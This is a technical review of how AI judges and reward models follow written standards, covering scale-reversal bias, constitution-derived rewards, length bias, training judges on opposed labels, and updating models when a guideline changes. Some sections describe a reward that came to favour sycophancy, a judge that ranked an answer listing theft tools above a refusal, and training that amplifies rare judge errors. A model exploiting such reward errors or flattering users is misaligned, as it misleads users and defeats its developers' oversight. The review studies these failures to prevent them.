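Reversing the numbers reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 configurations, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini lost the most, 24.9 points. GPT-5.4 lost 4.2 points, a quarter of Gemma 4 31B's loss, although each model's scores matched across the two scales at about the same rate. Gemma lost more because it repeated its scores almost perfectly when the scale stayed the same. On a benchmark with a 10-point scale, Gemma lost 33.3 points.

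A larger model didn't solve the problem. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters lost more agreement than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

The effect also depended on what the judges assessed. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest when they checked whether a summary was consistent with its source, and larger when they rated its coherence or relevance. The paper suggests that judges are less sensitive to the numbers when they can check an answer against another text. If so, a criterion tied to a specific passage should be safer than one about general quality. But on another benchmark, safety was among the most affected capabilities, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

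To correct this bias, the paper proposes scoring each answer on both scales, converting the reversed score, and averaging the two. If a judge ignores the descriptions and gives an answer 4 on both scales, the reversed 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. An answer that gets 2 on both scales also averages 3. Averaging therefore removes the bias, but if a judge ignores the descriptions completely, it also removes all information about which answers the judge thought were better.

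The tested judges didn't ignore the instructions completely, and averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 configurations, though often only slightly. On benchmarks where judges had to identify the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 configurations, fell in two and stayed the same in two. Averaging requires scoring every answer twice. A developer who can choose the scale can avoid the second run by showing the judge the usual order and having a program convert the scores afterward.

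### A principle with the wrong weight

A judge's habits can also affect how much each part of a document counts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They had a language model turn the constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments.

Each of three open models then scored a set of answers on every criterion and ranked the same answers with the constitution as a guide. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers calculated the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings instead of setting them by hand. A positive weight on a criterion means the model tended to rank answers higher if they showed more of that behavior, other scores being equal.

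One criterion measures sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. An answer that agrees with a user isn't necessarily sycophantic, since the user may be right. The scoring model therefore compared the original answer with new answers to the same question with the user's opinion removed. If the assessment changed, the original answer received a higher sycophancy score.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have a negative weight. The weight was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. Although Gemma used the constitution to rank the answers, the resulting reward favored sycophancy. The weight may partly reflect other features that often occur with sycophancy, such as warmth, if the criteria don't capture them well. But a developer who trains a model on this reward would encourage sycophancy either way.

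Here the developer can see the wrong sign in the list of weights and change it. With a conventional reward model, the developer might not have noticed the problem. Gaebler and colleagues replaced Gemma's weight with a penalty and tested the effect by asking trained models to rate poems and mathematical solutions. Each prompt had two versions, one in which the user liked the text and one in which the user disliked it. A stronger penalty brought the two ratings closer together for all three models. This also happened with written arguments, which had been left out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

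They also tried a sign constraint, which prevents desirable behaviors from getting negative weights and undesirable ones from getting positive weights. They exempted two criteria on political arguments. Under the constraint, the rankings still determine how much each criterion matters, but they can't turn a prohibition into a reward. For Gemma, the constraint would most likely set the weight on sycophancy to zero. This would remove the reward for sycophancy without adding a penalty, so the developer would still have to choose the size of the penalty. The constrained rewards gave similar results in the other experiments.

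The choice of criteria also limits which scoring habits can affect the reward. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models learned this bias and passed it on to the models trained with them. Models trained with rewards based on the criteria acquired much less of it. One criterion measured whether an answer treated people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly favor the stereotype.

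### A house style that asks for short answers

Suppose a railway company has a house style for its chatbot: "Answer in no more than 40 words. No greetings, lists or emojis." A passenger asks whether they can take a bicycle on the 8:15 train. One answer is "Yes, but you need a bicycle reservation, which costs 5 euros." A second answer gives the same information in 120 words, with a greeting, a list of tips and an offer of further help.

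The judge has learned to favor long answers. Without the style guide, it gives the long answer an 80 percent probability of being better, which is a lead of about 1.4 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. With the guide in its prompt, the lead falls to 0.4 points, a probability of 60 percent, so the judge still chooses the wrong answer. If similar cases give similar results, the company will train its chatbot to break the house style.

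The company can measure the habit by writing a second guide that asks for detailed answers. Let $L_S$ be the long answer's lead under the guide that asks for short answers, and $L_D$ its lead under the guide that asks for detail. If the two guides are equally forceful, the habit $h$ and the effect of the text $e$ are

$$h = \frac{L_D + L_S}{2} \qquad e = \frac{L_D - L_S}{2}$$

If $L_D$ is 2.4 and $L_S$ is 0.4, the habit ($h$) contributes 1.4 points and the text ($e$) contributes 1. The judge follows both guides only if $e$ is larger than the size of $h$, so here it fails to follow one of them. Testing only the guide that asks for detail would hide this failure, because the habit and the text then favor the same answer.

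There is little direct evidence on how judges handle length when instructions contradict their habits. The closest result is from the Chatbot Arena test by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, which covered answer quality in general rather than length. An instruction to prefer poor answers weakened a reward model's preferences without reversing them. It also isn't certain whether a judge's habit will be to favor long or short answers. Developers who tune a judge to do well on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is more often the better one, could end up with a judge that favors short answers.

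There is a little more evidence on format. Zhang and colleagues point out that many DynaBench rules concern style, such as "Never use emojis" or "Thank the customer when signing off". DynaGuard's low score in the rule-removal test may partly reflect style rules it kept enforcing after they were removed. If the railway company lifted its ban on emojis, a judge like this might keep penalizing them. *LPG* doesn't report style rules separately, so it's unclear how much they contributed. Removing a ban is also an easier change for a judge to follow than requiring something it normally marks down.

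Fortunately, the company doesn't need a judge to count words. A program can check the length and look for lists and emojis, and the judge can score everything else. But the judge's preference for long answers can still affect the other criteria:

| Criterion | Checked by | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question correctly (4 points) | Judge | 4 | 4 |
| Is clear and helpful (up to 4 points) | Judge | 1 | 4 |
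| Has no more than 40 words (2 points) | Program | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **8** |

The program applies the word limit correctly, but the long answer still wins. The judge has given it three extra points for being "clear and helpful", probably because it is longer. Raising the value of the word limit to 6 points would put the short answer ahead, 11 to 8. It would be safer to give any answer over 40 words a total of zero, regardless of the judge's score.

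The program doesn't remove the judge's preference for longer answers below the limit. If one answer has 11 words and another has 39, both pass the program's check, and the judge will tend to score the second higher. Over many rounds of training, the chatbot's answers may grow until most of them are close to 40 words. The company may not mind, since the guide allows answers of that length. If it wants answers to be as short as possible, it has to add that to the guide, and the program could deduct a small amount for each word.

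To check whether length affects scores on the remaining criteria, the company can write the same facts at several lengths, all within the limit, and have the judge score each version for clarity. If the scores rise with word count, the criterion is partly measuring length. The company could then replace "clear and helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether the answer states the price and the need for a reservation. Both answers about the bicycle would pass, and the judge would be less able to reward the extra 110 words.

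## Training judges to follow standards they have not seen

Narrower criteria limit how much a judge's existing tendencies affect its scores. A developer can also try to train the judge to follow whatever document it receives. The obvious method is to train it on expert labels made under the current guideline, with that guideline in its prompt, but the judge can learn to match those labels without using the guideline.

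### Two judges that fit the same data

Suppose every training example comes with the same document, $D_0$. Let $f(x, y, D)$ be a judge that uses its document, and define a second judge, $g$, that has no document in its input:

$$g(x, y) = f(x, y, D_0)$$

$$f(x_i, y_i, D_0) - g(x_i, y_i) = 0 \quad\text{for every training example } i$$

The two judges give every training example the same score, so they have the same training loss. Their scores differ only under other documents, which the training data don't contain. Adding more examples doesn't help if they all come with $D_0$.

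In an extreme case, Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on only the most permissive of their five image policies, under which every image is safe. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given outputs. The model then called every image safe, which fit its training data perfectly, and it scored 100 under that policy and 0 under the other four.

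Opposed labels break the tie. Suppose experts compare the two aspirin answers under both editions, and prefer Answer A under the 2016 text and Answer B under the 2022 text. The judge $g$ has to give Answer B the same probability $p$ both times. Its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p) \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The lowest value occurs at $p = 0.5$, where $g$ is only guessing. A judge that gives the right answer a two-point lead under each edition has a loss of 0.13, so training now favors the judge that uses the document.

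Opposed examples have to make up a substantial share of the data. If they are rare, a judge can ignore the document and lose little accuracy. Two documents are also too few, because a judge could learn to prefer Answer A whenever the title contains "2016" and ignore the rest of the text. This shortcut fits every opposed pair from those two editions but fails on the next edition. The developer therefore needs many documents for training and separate ones for testing.

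A dataset can also have many documents but no opposed labels, with different answers for each document. A judge that doesn't see the documents could then fit the data only by finding some other pattern in the answers. Whether it can find one depends on how the developers collected the answers.

### Reward models for any written principle

*SALMON* (2023), by Sun, Shen and colleagues, introduced "instructable reward models", which score answers by explicit instructions. According to Yu and colleagues, the project released the language model trained with these rewards, but not the reward model or its synthetic training data. They add that the project didn't systematically test how well the reward model adapted to new principles.

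*R3* (2025) describes "rubric-agnostic" reward models, which aren't tied to one set of criteria. They learned to explain their scores by training on reasoning written by another model, a method called reasoning distillation. After two stages of quality filtering, their training sets were about a tenth the size of those used for many competing models, yet the R3 models matched or beat the best existing models on reward-model benchmarks. A small, carefully filtered dataset can therefore produce an accurate judge, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the judge's verdicts depend on the rubric.

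Yu and colleagues built a test, RABench, to measure how well their reward model, RewardAnything, follows principles it has not seen. They wrote 200 principles in five categories: content, logic, structure, style and tone. For example, one principle favors clear, concise language without jargon, and another favors detailed answers with examples. They used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for the test.

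For each combination of a principle and a question in RABench, ten language models wrote answers meant to follow the principle. Four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored the answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them. A program combined their judgments by searching each model's ranking for the longest sequence of answers whose order at least three of the four models supported. Two people checked every result, and Yu and colleagues kept only rankings that both accepted. The final test has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

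The training data came from the same procedure, but with different questions and no human check. They contain about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

### How GRPO trains a judge

RewardAnything started as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. ("Policy" in this name is the technical term for the model in training, not a written rule.) The training repeats four steps:

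1. The judge receives a principle, a question and several answers. It writes 20 evaluations of them, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. The evaluations differ because the model's output is partly random.
2. A program compares each evaluation with the reference ranking and gives it a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. If evaluation $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

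$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

4. The update makes evaluations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalizes the judge for moving too far from a reference version.

For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all the evaluations get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the judge learns nothing from that example.

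In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the text that the model should reproduce. With GRPO, the judge writes its own reasoning, and the developer only needs a way to reward the result.

The reward used to train RewardAnything gives 85 percent of its weight to accuracy and 15 percent to format. The format part checks, among other things, that the scores agree with the ranking. The accuracy part gives credit for scores close to the reference and penalizes reversed pairs according to how far apart the answers are. If three answers deserve 5, 2 and 1 points, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. This suits training, where confusing a good answer with a poor one does more damage than confusing two poor ones.

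### How much of RABench depends on the principle

RewardAnything ranked 81.9 percent of the RABench pairs correctly, almost as many as GPT-4.1. The other rows show what happened when Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method, along with two comparison models:

| Judge | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Credit only for exact matches with the reference | 78.2% |
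| No reasoning before the scores | 73.9% |
| Training on pairs instead of whole lists | 73.2% |
| FsfairX, a conventional scalar reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

The version without principles never saw the standard but still ranked 67.4 percent of the pairs correctly, 17.4 points better than guessing, which would give 50 percent. RewardAnything ranked 81.9 percent correctly, a lead of 31.9 points over guessing. The principle therefore accounts for 14.5 points, less than half of that lead.

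This is possible because of how Yu and colleagues collected the answers. Ten models of very different ability tried to follow the same principle, and the stronger ones probably followed it better and wrote better answers in general, so a judge that rewards general quality will often pick the right one. The answers can also reveal the principle. If eight out of ten contain gentle jokes, the principle probably asks for humor, and the two serious answers are probably worse.

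FsfairX's score raises the same question, since it did as well as the untrained Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues say they gave the principle to other reward models on another test, RM-Bench, but they don't say whether they did this for the scalar models on RABench. If FsfairX didn't receive the principles, a judge can solve over 70 percent of the test without them. Even if it did, its score doesn't show whether it used them.

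The untrained Qwen3-8B may also be a better judge than its 71.3 percent accuracy indicates. Yu and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. If a judge ranks every answer without ties, τ in percent should be about twice its accuracy, minus 100, which is 43 for both FsfairX and Qwen3-8B. FsfairX scored 42.9, but Qwen3-8B scored 53.0, probably because its accuracy counts some ties or unusable outputs as errors. If so, part of RewardAnything's 10.6-point gain comes from cleaner output rather than better use of the principle.

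The labels favor some of the judges. GPT-4.1 is one of the four models that produced the reference rankings, and RewardAnything was trained on rankings from the same four. The test principles were new to RewardAnything, but it had already been trained to match how these models rank responses. The human check only partly corrects this bias, because the annotators approved or rejected a finished ranking instead of making their own.

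RABench also has no cases where the same answers should get opposite verdicts under different principles, because the models wrote new answers for each principle. The training data lack such cases too, so a judge could in theory fit the data perfectly without seeing the principles. Yu and colleagues could add such cases by ranking each set of answers under a second, conflicting principle.

One example in the paper does suggest that a principle can override a judge's strong preferences. The principle was to tease gently, and the user asked for the best strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 5 points to an answer that joked about the idea and then advised against it, 2 points to one that opened with a joke and then began to list tools for the theft, and 1 point to a serious refusal that listed legal alternatives. The judge was instructed to put the principle above its usual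 preferences but not to endorse harmful content, yet it scored the answer that listed tools above the refusal because that answer was funnier.

In the hard part of RM-Bench, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed and neatly formatted. With a principle that put correctness first, RewardAnything chose the correct answer 84.4 percent of the time, compared with 74.4 percent for Qwen3-8B before training. RewardAnything did well with principles that clearly ranked correctness above length, but notably worse with one that valued them equally. Asking for "accurate and detailed" answers could even work less well than "Good responses are preferred". A standard with several aims should therefore state which one takes priority.

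### The same image under opposite policies

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard, an image classifier, on the kind of opposed examples that RewardAnything lacks. Its prompt contains seven policies, each covering one risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The classifier outputs "false" if the image is permitted, or "true" and the number of the violated category if it is not.

The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples. Song and colleagues shuffle the policies and change their labels, so that the model can't rely on a rule's position or name. The second stage uses 3,816 examples in matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair have the same image, but the policy in one blocks it and the policy in the other permits it. Let $q^+$ be the prompt with the blocking policy, $q^-$ the one with the permissive policy, and $s$ the model's score for the verdict "unsafe".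 Part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(q^+) - s(q^-)\,]\big)$$

where $m$ is the lead that the blocking policy should produce. If $m$ is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the loss is 0.7. It falls to zero once the lead reaches 1. A model that ignores the policy always gives both prompts the same score, so its loss stays at $m$ however well it recognizes risky images.

Song and colleagues tested the result on PolicyShiftBench with 16 policies from the family used in the first stage and 12 held-out ones. The pair score is their Policy Shift Score, which gives credit only if the model is right under both policies:

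| Model | Pair score, familiar family | Pair score, held-out policies | Accuracy, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 9.5 | 0.0 | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 45.4 | 55.9 | 78.3% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 | 67.2% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, both stages | 73.8 | 70.4 | 69.9% |

Some of the held-out examples form pairs in which the same image calls for opposite verdicts under different policies. Before training, a small model never got both verdicts in a pair right. After training, it did so for about 70 percent of the pairs, which is the best evidence so far that a judge can learn to follow rules it hasn't seen. Across all held-out examples, however, Gemini was more accurate than the trained model, and people reached 90 percent accuracy.

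The first stage alone raised the held-out pair score from 0 to 57.5. The second stage raised it by another 13 points but lowered the model's score on the familiar policies by 9 points. For the version with 3 billion parameters, the second stage hardly changed the held-out score, which went from 52.2 to 50.5. Shuffling the policies improved the larger model's first-stage average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its held-out pair score by 9.7.

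In Song and colleagues' experiment, opposed examples weren't enough by themselves. When they kept the matched examples but removed $L_{\text{pair}}$, which compares the two prompts directly, the larger model's average F1 was 59.2, compared with 76.9 for the full method and 72.9 after the first stage alone. With opposed labels, a judge that uses the policy can achieve a lower ordinary loss, but a short training run may not find such a judge.

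The ability carried over to SafeEditBench, the five-policy test by Piao and colleagues, where PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 and the model it started from scored 48.7.

### Relabeling an example after changing the rule

Developers can also create opposed labels by editing a rule. *SingGuard* (2026), by Bai, He and colleagues at Ant Group, describes a safety classifier for text and images trained on such counterfactual labels. The team narrowed or widened a rule, added an exemption, or changed what evidence it required, then relabeled the same content under the new wording. For other examples, a language model wrote an entirely new rule and other models checked it. The team argues that adding a policy to the prompt isn't enough to make a classifier adapt, because classifiers often learn to connect certain content with a fixed label.

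The prompts also varied in how they presented the rules. Some had the full list and others only one rule, and the titles, numbering and wording changed. This makes it harder for the model to learn shortcuts, such as relying on the year in the title.

Their test has 500 examples for each of four kinds of change. The table shows the accuracy of SingGuard, with reasoning, and of the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B:

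| Change in the rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule replaces the one the content broke, and also prohibits it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| A new rule prohibits content that used to be safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| The rule the content broke is gone | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Only unrelated rules are new | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard was much better at enforcing new prohibitions, but no better at dropping old ones. Its training included examples of both, so a lack of examples doesn't obviously explain the difference. The model may have become more likely to label content unsafe, but that can't fully explain the difference, because its accuracy on safe content fell by only about two points on average.

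SingGuard missed 43 percent of the violations that only a new rule prohibited, even though it was trained on more than three million samples. Some of these misses may be labeling errors, since language models wrote and checked the rules. The test reports accuracy separately for each kind of change, so it doesn't show how often SingGuard judged the same content correctly under two opposing policies.

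### Learning to recognize content before judging it

A judge can fail under a new policy because it misses the relevant detail. SafeGuard-VL, a method by Piao and colleagues, therefore separates recognition from judgment.

In the first stage, Qwen2.5-VL learns to describe harmful images without classifying them. It tends to leave out sexual or violent details when it captions an image, so a more permissive model adds them to the caption and changes as little else as possible. Qwen2.5-VL then trains on about 100,000 of these captions. In the second stage, it receives images with policies and learns through GRPO to give the right verdict.

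On UnsafeBench, a collection of harmful and harmless images, the model's score rose from 41.7 to 67.0 after the first stage and to 72.2 after the second. This test used one policy throughout, so the gain shows that the model got better at recognizing harmful images rather than at adapting to a changed rule.

The results are less encouraging when the policy changes. A version trained with only the reinforcement learning stage scored 45.6 on SafeEditBench, below the untrained model's 48.7. Song and colleagues also tested this version on PolicyShiftBench, where its average pair score was 4.0, compared with 4.8 for the untrained model. Learning from policy labels had improved its score on UnsafeBench but not its response to a different policy.

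Piao and colleagues then added pairs of images that were nearly identical except for the harmful part, for instance with a weapon changed into a camera. This raised the SafeEditBench score to 49.4, slightly above the untrained model. Such pairs teach a judge which detail matters, but the policy is the same for both images, so a judge that ignores it can still label them correctly. A judge can't do this when the same image has opposite labels under two policies.

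### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Reasoning before scoring helped more in one study than in the other. RewardAnything lost 8 points on RABench when it had to score without reasoning, though that may overstate the benefit, since the model had been trained to reason first. SingGuard's average accuracy under changed rules was 74.2 percent with reasoning and 72.0 percent without, but reasoning took 7.3 seconds per example instead of 0.4. A mixed mode, in which the model reasons only if it isn't confident in its first verdict, reached 73.8 percent in 0.7 seconds. A developer who needs millions of scores for training would probably choose the mixed mode.

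Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that their larger model did worse when it learned to reason before answering. After the first stage of training, its held-out pair score was 41.4, compared with 57.5 when it answered directly. Reasoning did help models without this training, raising Qwen3.5-35B's average pair score from 18.6 to 29.8.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. RewardAnything has to compare up to ten answers by a broad principle, while PolicyShiftGuard has to match the contents of an image to a short rule. Reasoning can also repeat an early mistake. The SingGuard team noticed that after supervised fine-tuning, the model's reasoning tended to justify the verdict it had already given. During reinforcement learning, they therefore excluded the first word of the output from the update and rewarded only the final answer, so that the model could correct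 itself.

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning in three of the studies, but none shows it was essential. On RABench, Qwen3-8B scored 9 points lower after supervised fine-tuning than before it. Yu and colleagues describe training data that contain scores and rankings but no reasoning, so the model may have learned to skip its reasoning. SingGuard's accuracy under changed rules rose from 70.9 to 74.2 percent with reinforcement learning, which followed supervised fine-tuning and used a larger share of difficult examples.

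Piao and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when the model trained on a single policy. When that was their fourth policy, supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score on it from 70.9 to 73.7 but lowered its score on the fifth from 70.3 to 58.4. Reinforcement learning raised both scores, to 75.2 and 73.6. With the most permissive policy, however, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 47 to 50, although a judge that called everything safe would have scored 100. Reinforcement learning may preserve a judge's other abilities partly because it changes the judge less.

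In the study by Song and colleagues, a judge trained by direct supervision with the pair loss had a held-out pair score of 70.4, compared with 46.8 for a judge trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning. This shows that a judge can learn to follow new policies without reinforcement learning. The two judges differed in both output and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap.

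The evidence for opposed labels is stronger. The pair loss produced a large gain in a controlled comparison, and the model also improved on another group's policies. The reversing examples of Pitis, Xiao and colleagues had a similar effect on a scalar reward model. Using many different documents may also help, but this is less certain because none of these studies trained the same judge on, say, 10, 50 and 150 documents and compared the results.

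### From short rules to whole guidelines

None of these results covers a long professional document. Each of RewardAnything's 200 principles is a sentence or a short paragraph, and 83 of them concern style or tone. Its training limited the whole input, including the question and all the answers, to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The average NICE guideline is more than six times that length. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their policies don't fully represent long, user-written rules or texts written like legal documents.

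A judge could follow every one-line principle and still miss an exclusion several pages into a guideline. To train judges to catch such exclusions, developers could create opposed examples from edited guidelines, such as the aspirin recommendation with its age limit raised from 60 to 65. They would have to base the new labels on the edited text, because keeping the old labels would teach the judge to disregard the new edition, as in C2.

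The edits also need to vary. If they always change the main recommendation, the judge can learn to check only that part and miss a revision to an exclusion. Some edits should change exclusions, doses or definitions, and others should change only the wording and leave the right verdict the same. For the test, developers should hold out whole guidelines, preferably from other medical specialties. A judge that has trained on ten altered versions of the aspirin recommendation may handle the eleventh well but still rely on memory when it receives a new guideline for asthma.

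## What still has to be redone when the standard changes

Suppose a judge follows the 2022 aspirin edition without error. Its scores for Answers A and B reverse as soon as the developer replaces the file. But the model that talks to patients learned from the old scores, so it will keep telling the 62-year-old to decide with a doctor until the developer trains it on the new scores. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this as a general property of preference training: the training signal stops changing when data collection ends, and the deployed model stays fitted to the data collected by then.

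### Three ways to pass on a revision

Reranking, in which the judge picks the best of several finished answers, takes effect with the next question, but every question then costs several answers and several scores. It also helps only if the model sometimes writes an acceptable answer. If a share $p$ of its answers meets the new standard, the chance that at least one of $N$ does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

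With sixteen answers, the chance that Answer B appears at least once is 56 percent if $p$ is 5 percent and 15 percent if $p$ is 1 percent. The more thoroughly the old edition shaped the model, the less often the model produces Answer B for the judge to pick.

Another round of reinforcement learning moves the extra computation into training, and afterwards each answer takes no more computation than it did before. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models trained this way behave much like models whose answers a developer reranks with the same reward. The same shortage of good answers affects training. When $p$ is 1 percent, 85 percent of GRPO's groups of sixteen answers contain no Answer B to reward.

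Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tried both methods with ReVeR, their reward model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model that writes the answers. They trained it with GRPO and also with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs made of the best and worst of eight answers. MulDimIF, like IFEval, tests whether answers follow instructions:

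| Method | IFEval | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 answers | 75.3 → 85.1 | 49.2 → 60.3 |
| DPO | 77.0 → 81.7 | 51.7 → 58.7 |
| GRPO | 77.0 → 81.1 | 51.7 → 58.7 |

Reranking raised IFEval scores about twice as much as the other method, but it used sixteen times as much compute per question. The standard stayed the same throughout, so these gains don't show how well either method works after the standard is revised.

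Training can also damage behavior that the revision doesn't concern. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior even when the new data are harmless. *PolicyAlign* (2026) notes that training only on new data risks forgetting, while retraining on everything costs too much. A survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), describes a compromise in which developers train on current preferences and penalize departures from behavior they approved earlier. For the aspirin revision, the developer would have to exempt the old advice from this penalty, which would otherwise discourage the required change.

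The developer can instead give the document to the trained model as well as the judge. This also takes effect immediately, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models usually follow a current document. However, the text takes up part of every prompt, and the model, like the judge, can revert to what it learned in training. If both receive the same outdated file, they will agree and both be wrong.

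Developers can also put the document in the model's prompt during training. *RubricOpt* (2026) shows the model its rubric less and less as training proceeds, then tests it without the rubric. For aspirin, including the 2022 text in the prompt would make Answer B more common, so the judge would have examples of it to reward, and the model could later give that answer without the text.

### One written principle and 2,000 prompts

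Yu and colleagues tested whether RewardAnything's scores could be used to train a model. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with no preference labels. RewardAnything supplied the entire reward from one principle, which had not appeared in its own training. Under this principle, the model should refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones as rarely as possible, and decline gently and offer alternatives.

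The RewardAnything paper compares Qwen3-8B trained with its reward model to the original Qwen3-8B and to a model trained on the same prompts with Skywork, a conventional reward model that does well on safety tests. On XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, the RewardAnything-trained model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than either. It still refused harmful ones at a high rate, and more of its refusals showed empathy and offered alternatives. On MT-Bench, a test of general quality, GPT-4.1 clearly preferred its answers to the other two models'.

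A written principle can therefore train a model. It's less clear how much the wording contributed, because Yu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with RewardAnything under a different principle. GPT-4.1 also helped label RewardAnything's training data, so the judge and the evaluator may share some preferences.

They also didn't revise the principle and train again. The original Qwen3-8B already refused harmful requests, so most of the principle refined what it already did. A second run could start from the finished model and replace "decline gently and offer alternatives" with "decline in one sentence". Comparing the result with a fresh Qwen3-8B trained only on the new wording would show any effects of the first principle that remained after retraining.

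### Revising the standard during training

No published experiment appears to reverse a written standard midway through training and measure how the model follows the new one. Several systems do revise their rubrics during training, but the goal stays the same. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate good answers from better ones. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum points fixed, so rewards stay between 0 and 1. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps some criteria permanently fixed and lets a language model adjust the rest. The prompt for that language model includes a warning that drastic changes can destabilize the model being trained while learning is going well, but this is an instruction, not a measured result.

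*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a more informative test. After training a model while the rubric changed, the researchers started again using only the final rubric. In two comparisons, the second run recovered just 5.0 and 20.7 percent of the first run's gain. The order in which a model encounters its criteria evidently matters, so a model trained on the 2016 edition and then the 2022 edition may not end up like one trained on the 2022 edition alone.

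Two projects updated the rules of safety classifiers. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a classifier learned some rules first and others later, and reached an F1 of 0.97 on users' original questions for both groups of rules. *PolicyMem* (2026) added five sets of policies in sequence, and performance on the four earlier sets fell by an average of only 1.6 percent. But the new rules in these updates didn't contradict the old ones, and a classifier doesn't have to unlearn a way of answering.

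In a small simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks learn to break certain constraints in a sandbox, then to respect them in a human environment. After 2,000 rounds in the sandbox and 20,000 in the human environment, a network that trained on all its past experience still broke the constraints about 10 percent of the time, close to the sandbox's 9 percent share of its memory. Networks that trained only on the newest observation changed almost completely within five exposures per situation. Language models are far more complex, but the result gives developers a reason to remove old aspirin examples from the training data instead of diluting them with new ones.

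### How training finds the judge's errors

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If quality and error have the same variance, then on average only half of an answer's lead in score is a lead in quality. Choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality.

Rare errors can do more harm in training than in a test. Suppose the judge wrongly gives top marks to one kind of answer that makes up 1 in 200 of the model's outputs. A test on random outputs would barely detect the error. But if each round of training doubles the odds of that kind of answer, it will be the majority after eight rounds. A new edition of the guideline brings new errors like this, since no model has yet trained against the judge's reading of it.

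Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, observed such errors in a model that searches medical literature and answers questions. During training, a checker split each answer into claims and labeled each one as supported, neutral or contradicted by the retrieved passages. The reward was

$$R = r\,(1+\phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

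Here $r$ measures mainly how well the answer matches a reference, $K$ is the number of claims, and $p_k$ is the checker's confidence. The value of $s_k$ is 1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. $P$ is a penalty for a missing answer tag or a very short answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four checkers:

| Checker | Claims it marked as supported | Similarity to physicians' answers |
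|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | – | 0.538 |
| Meditron, a medical language model | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small classifier trained on clinical text | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o mini to split claims, Meditron to label them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o mini for both | 86.1% | 0.591 |

Meditron labeled at least 97 percent of claims neutral, although it does well on balanced tests of the same task. Because $\phi$ was near zero for every answer, the checker had no influence on training. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that any constant judge score also has no influence on training with a similar reward under GRPO.

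Meditron failed partly because the system cut retrieved passages off after 256 tokens, which left only a sentence or two. Extending the limit to 768 tokens raised the share of supported claims from 0 to 35.7 percent. A judge that passes its swap tests with the full guideline could fail in the same way if the training software cuts the guideline short.

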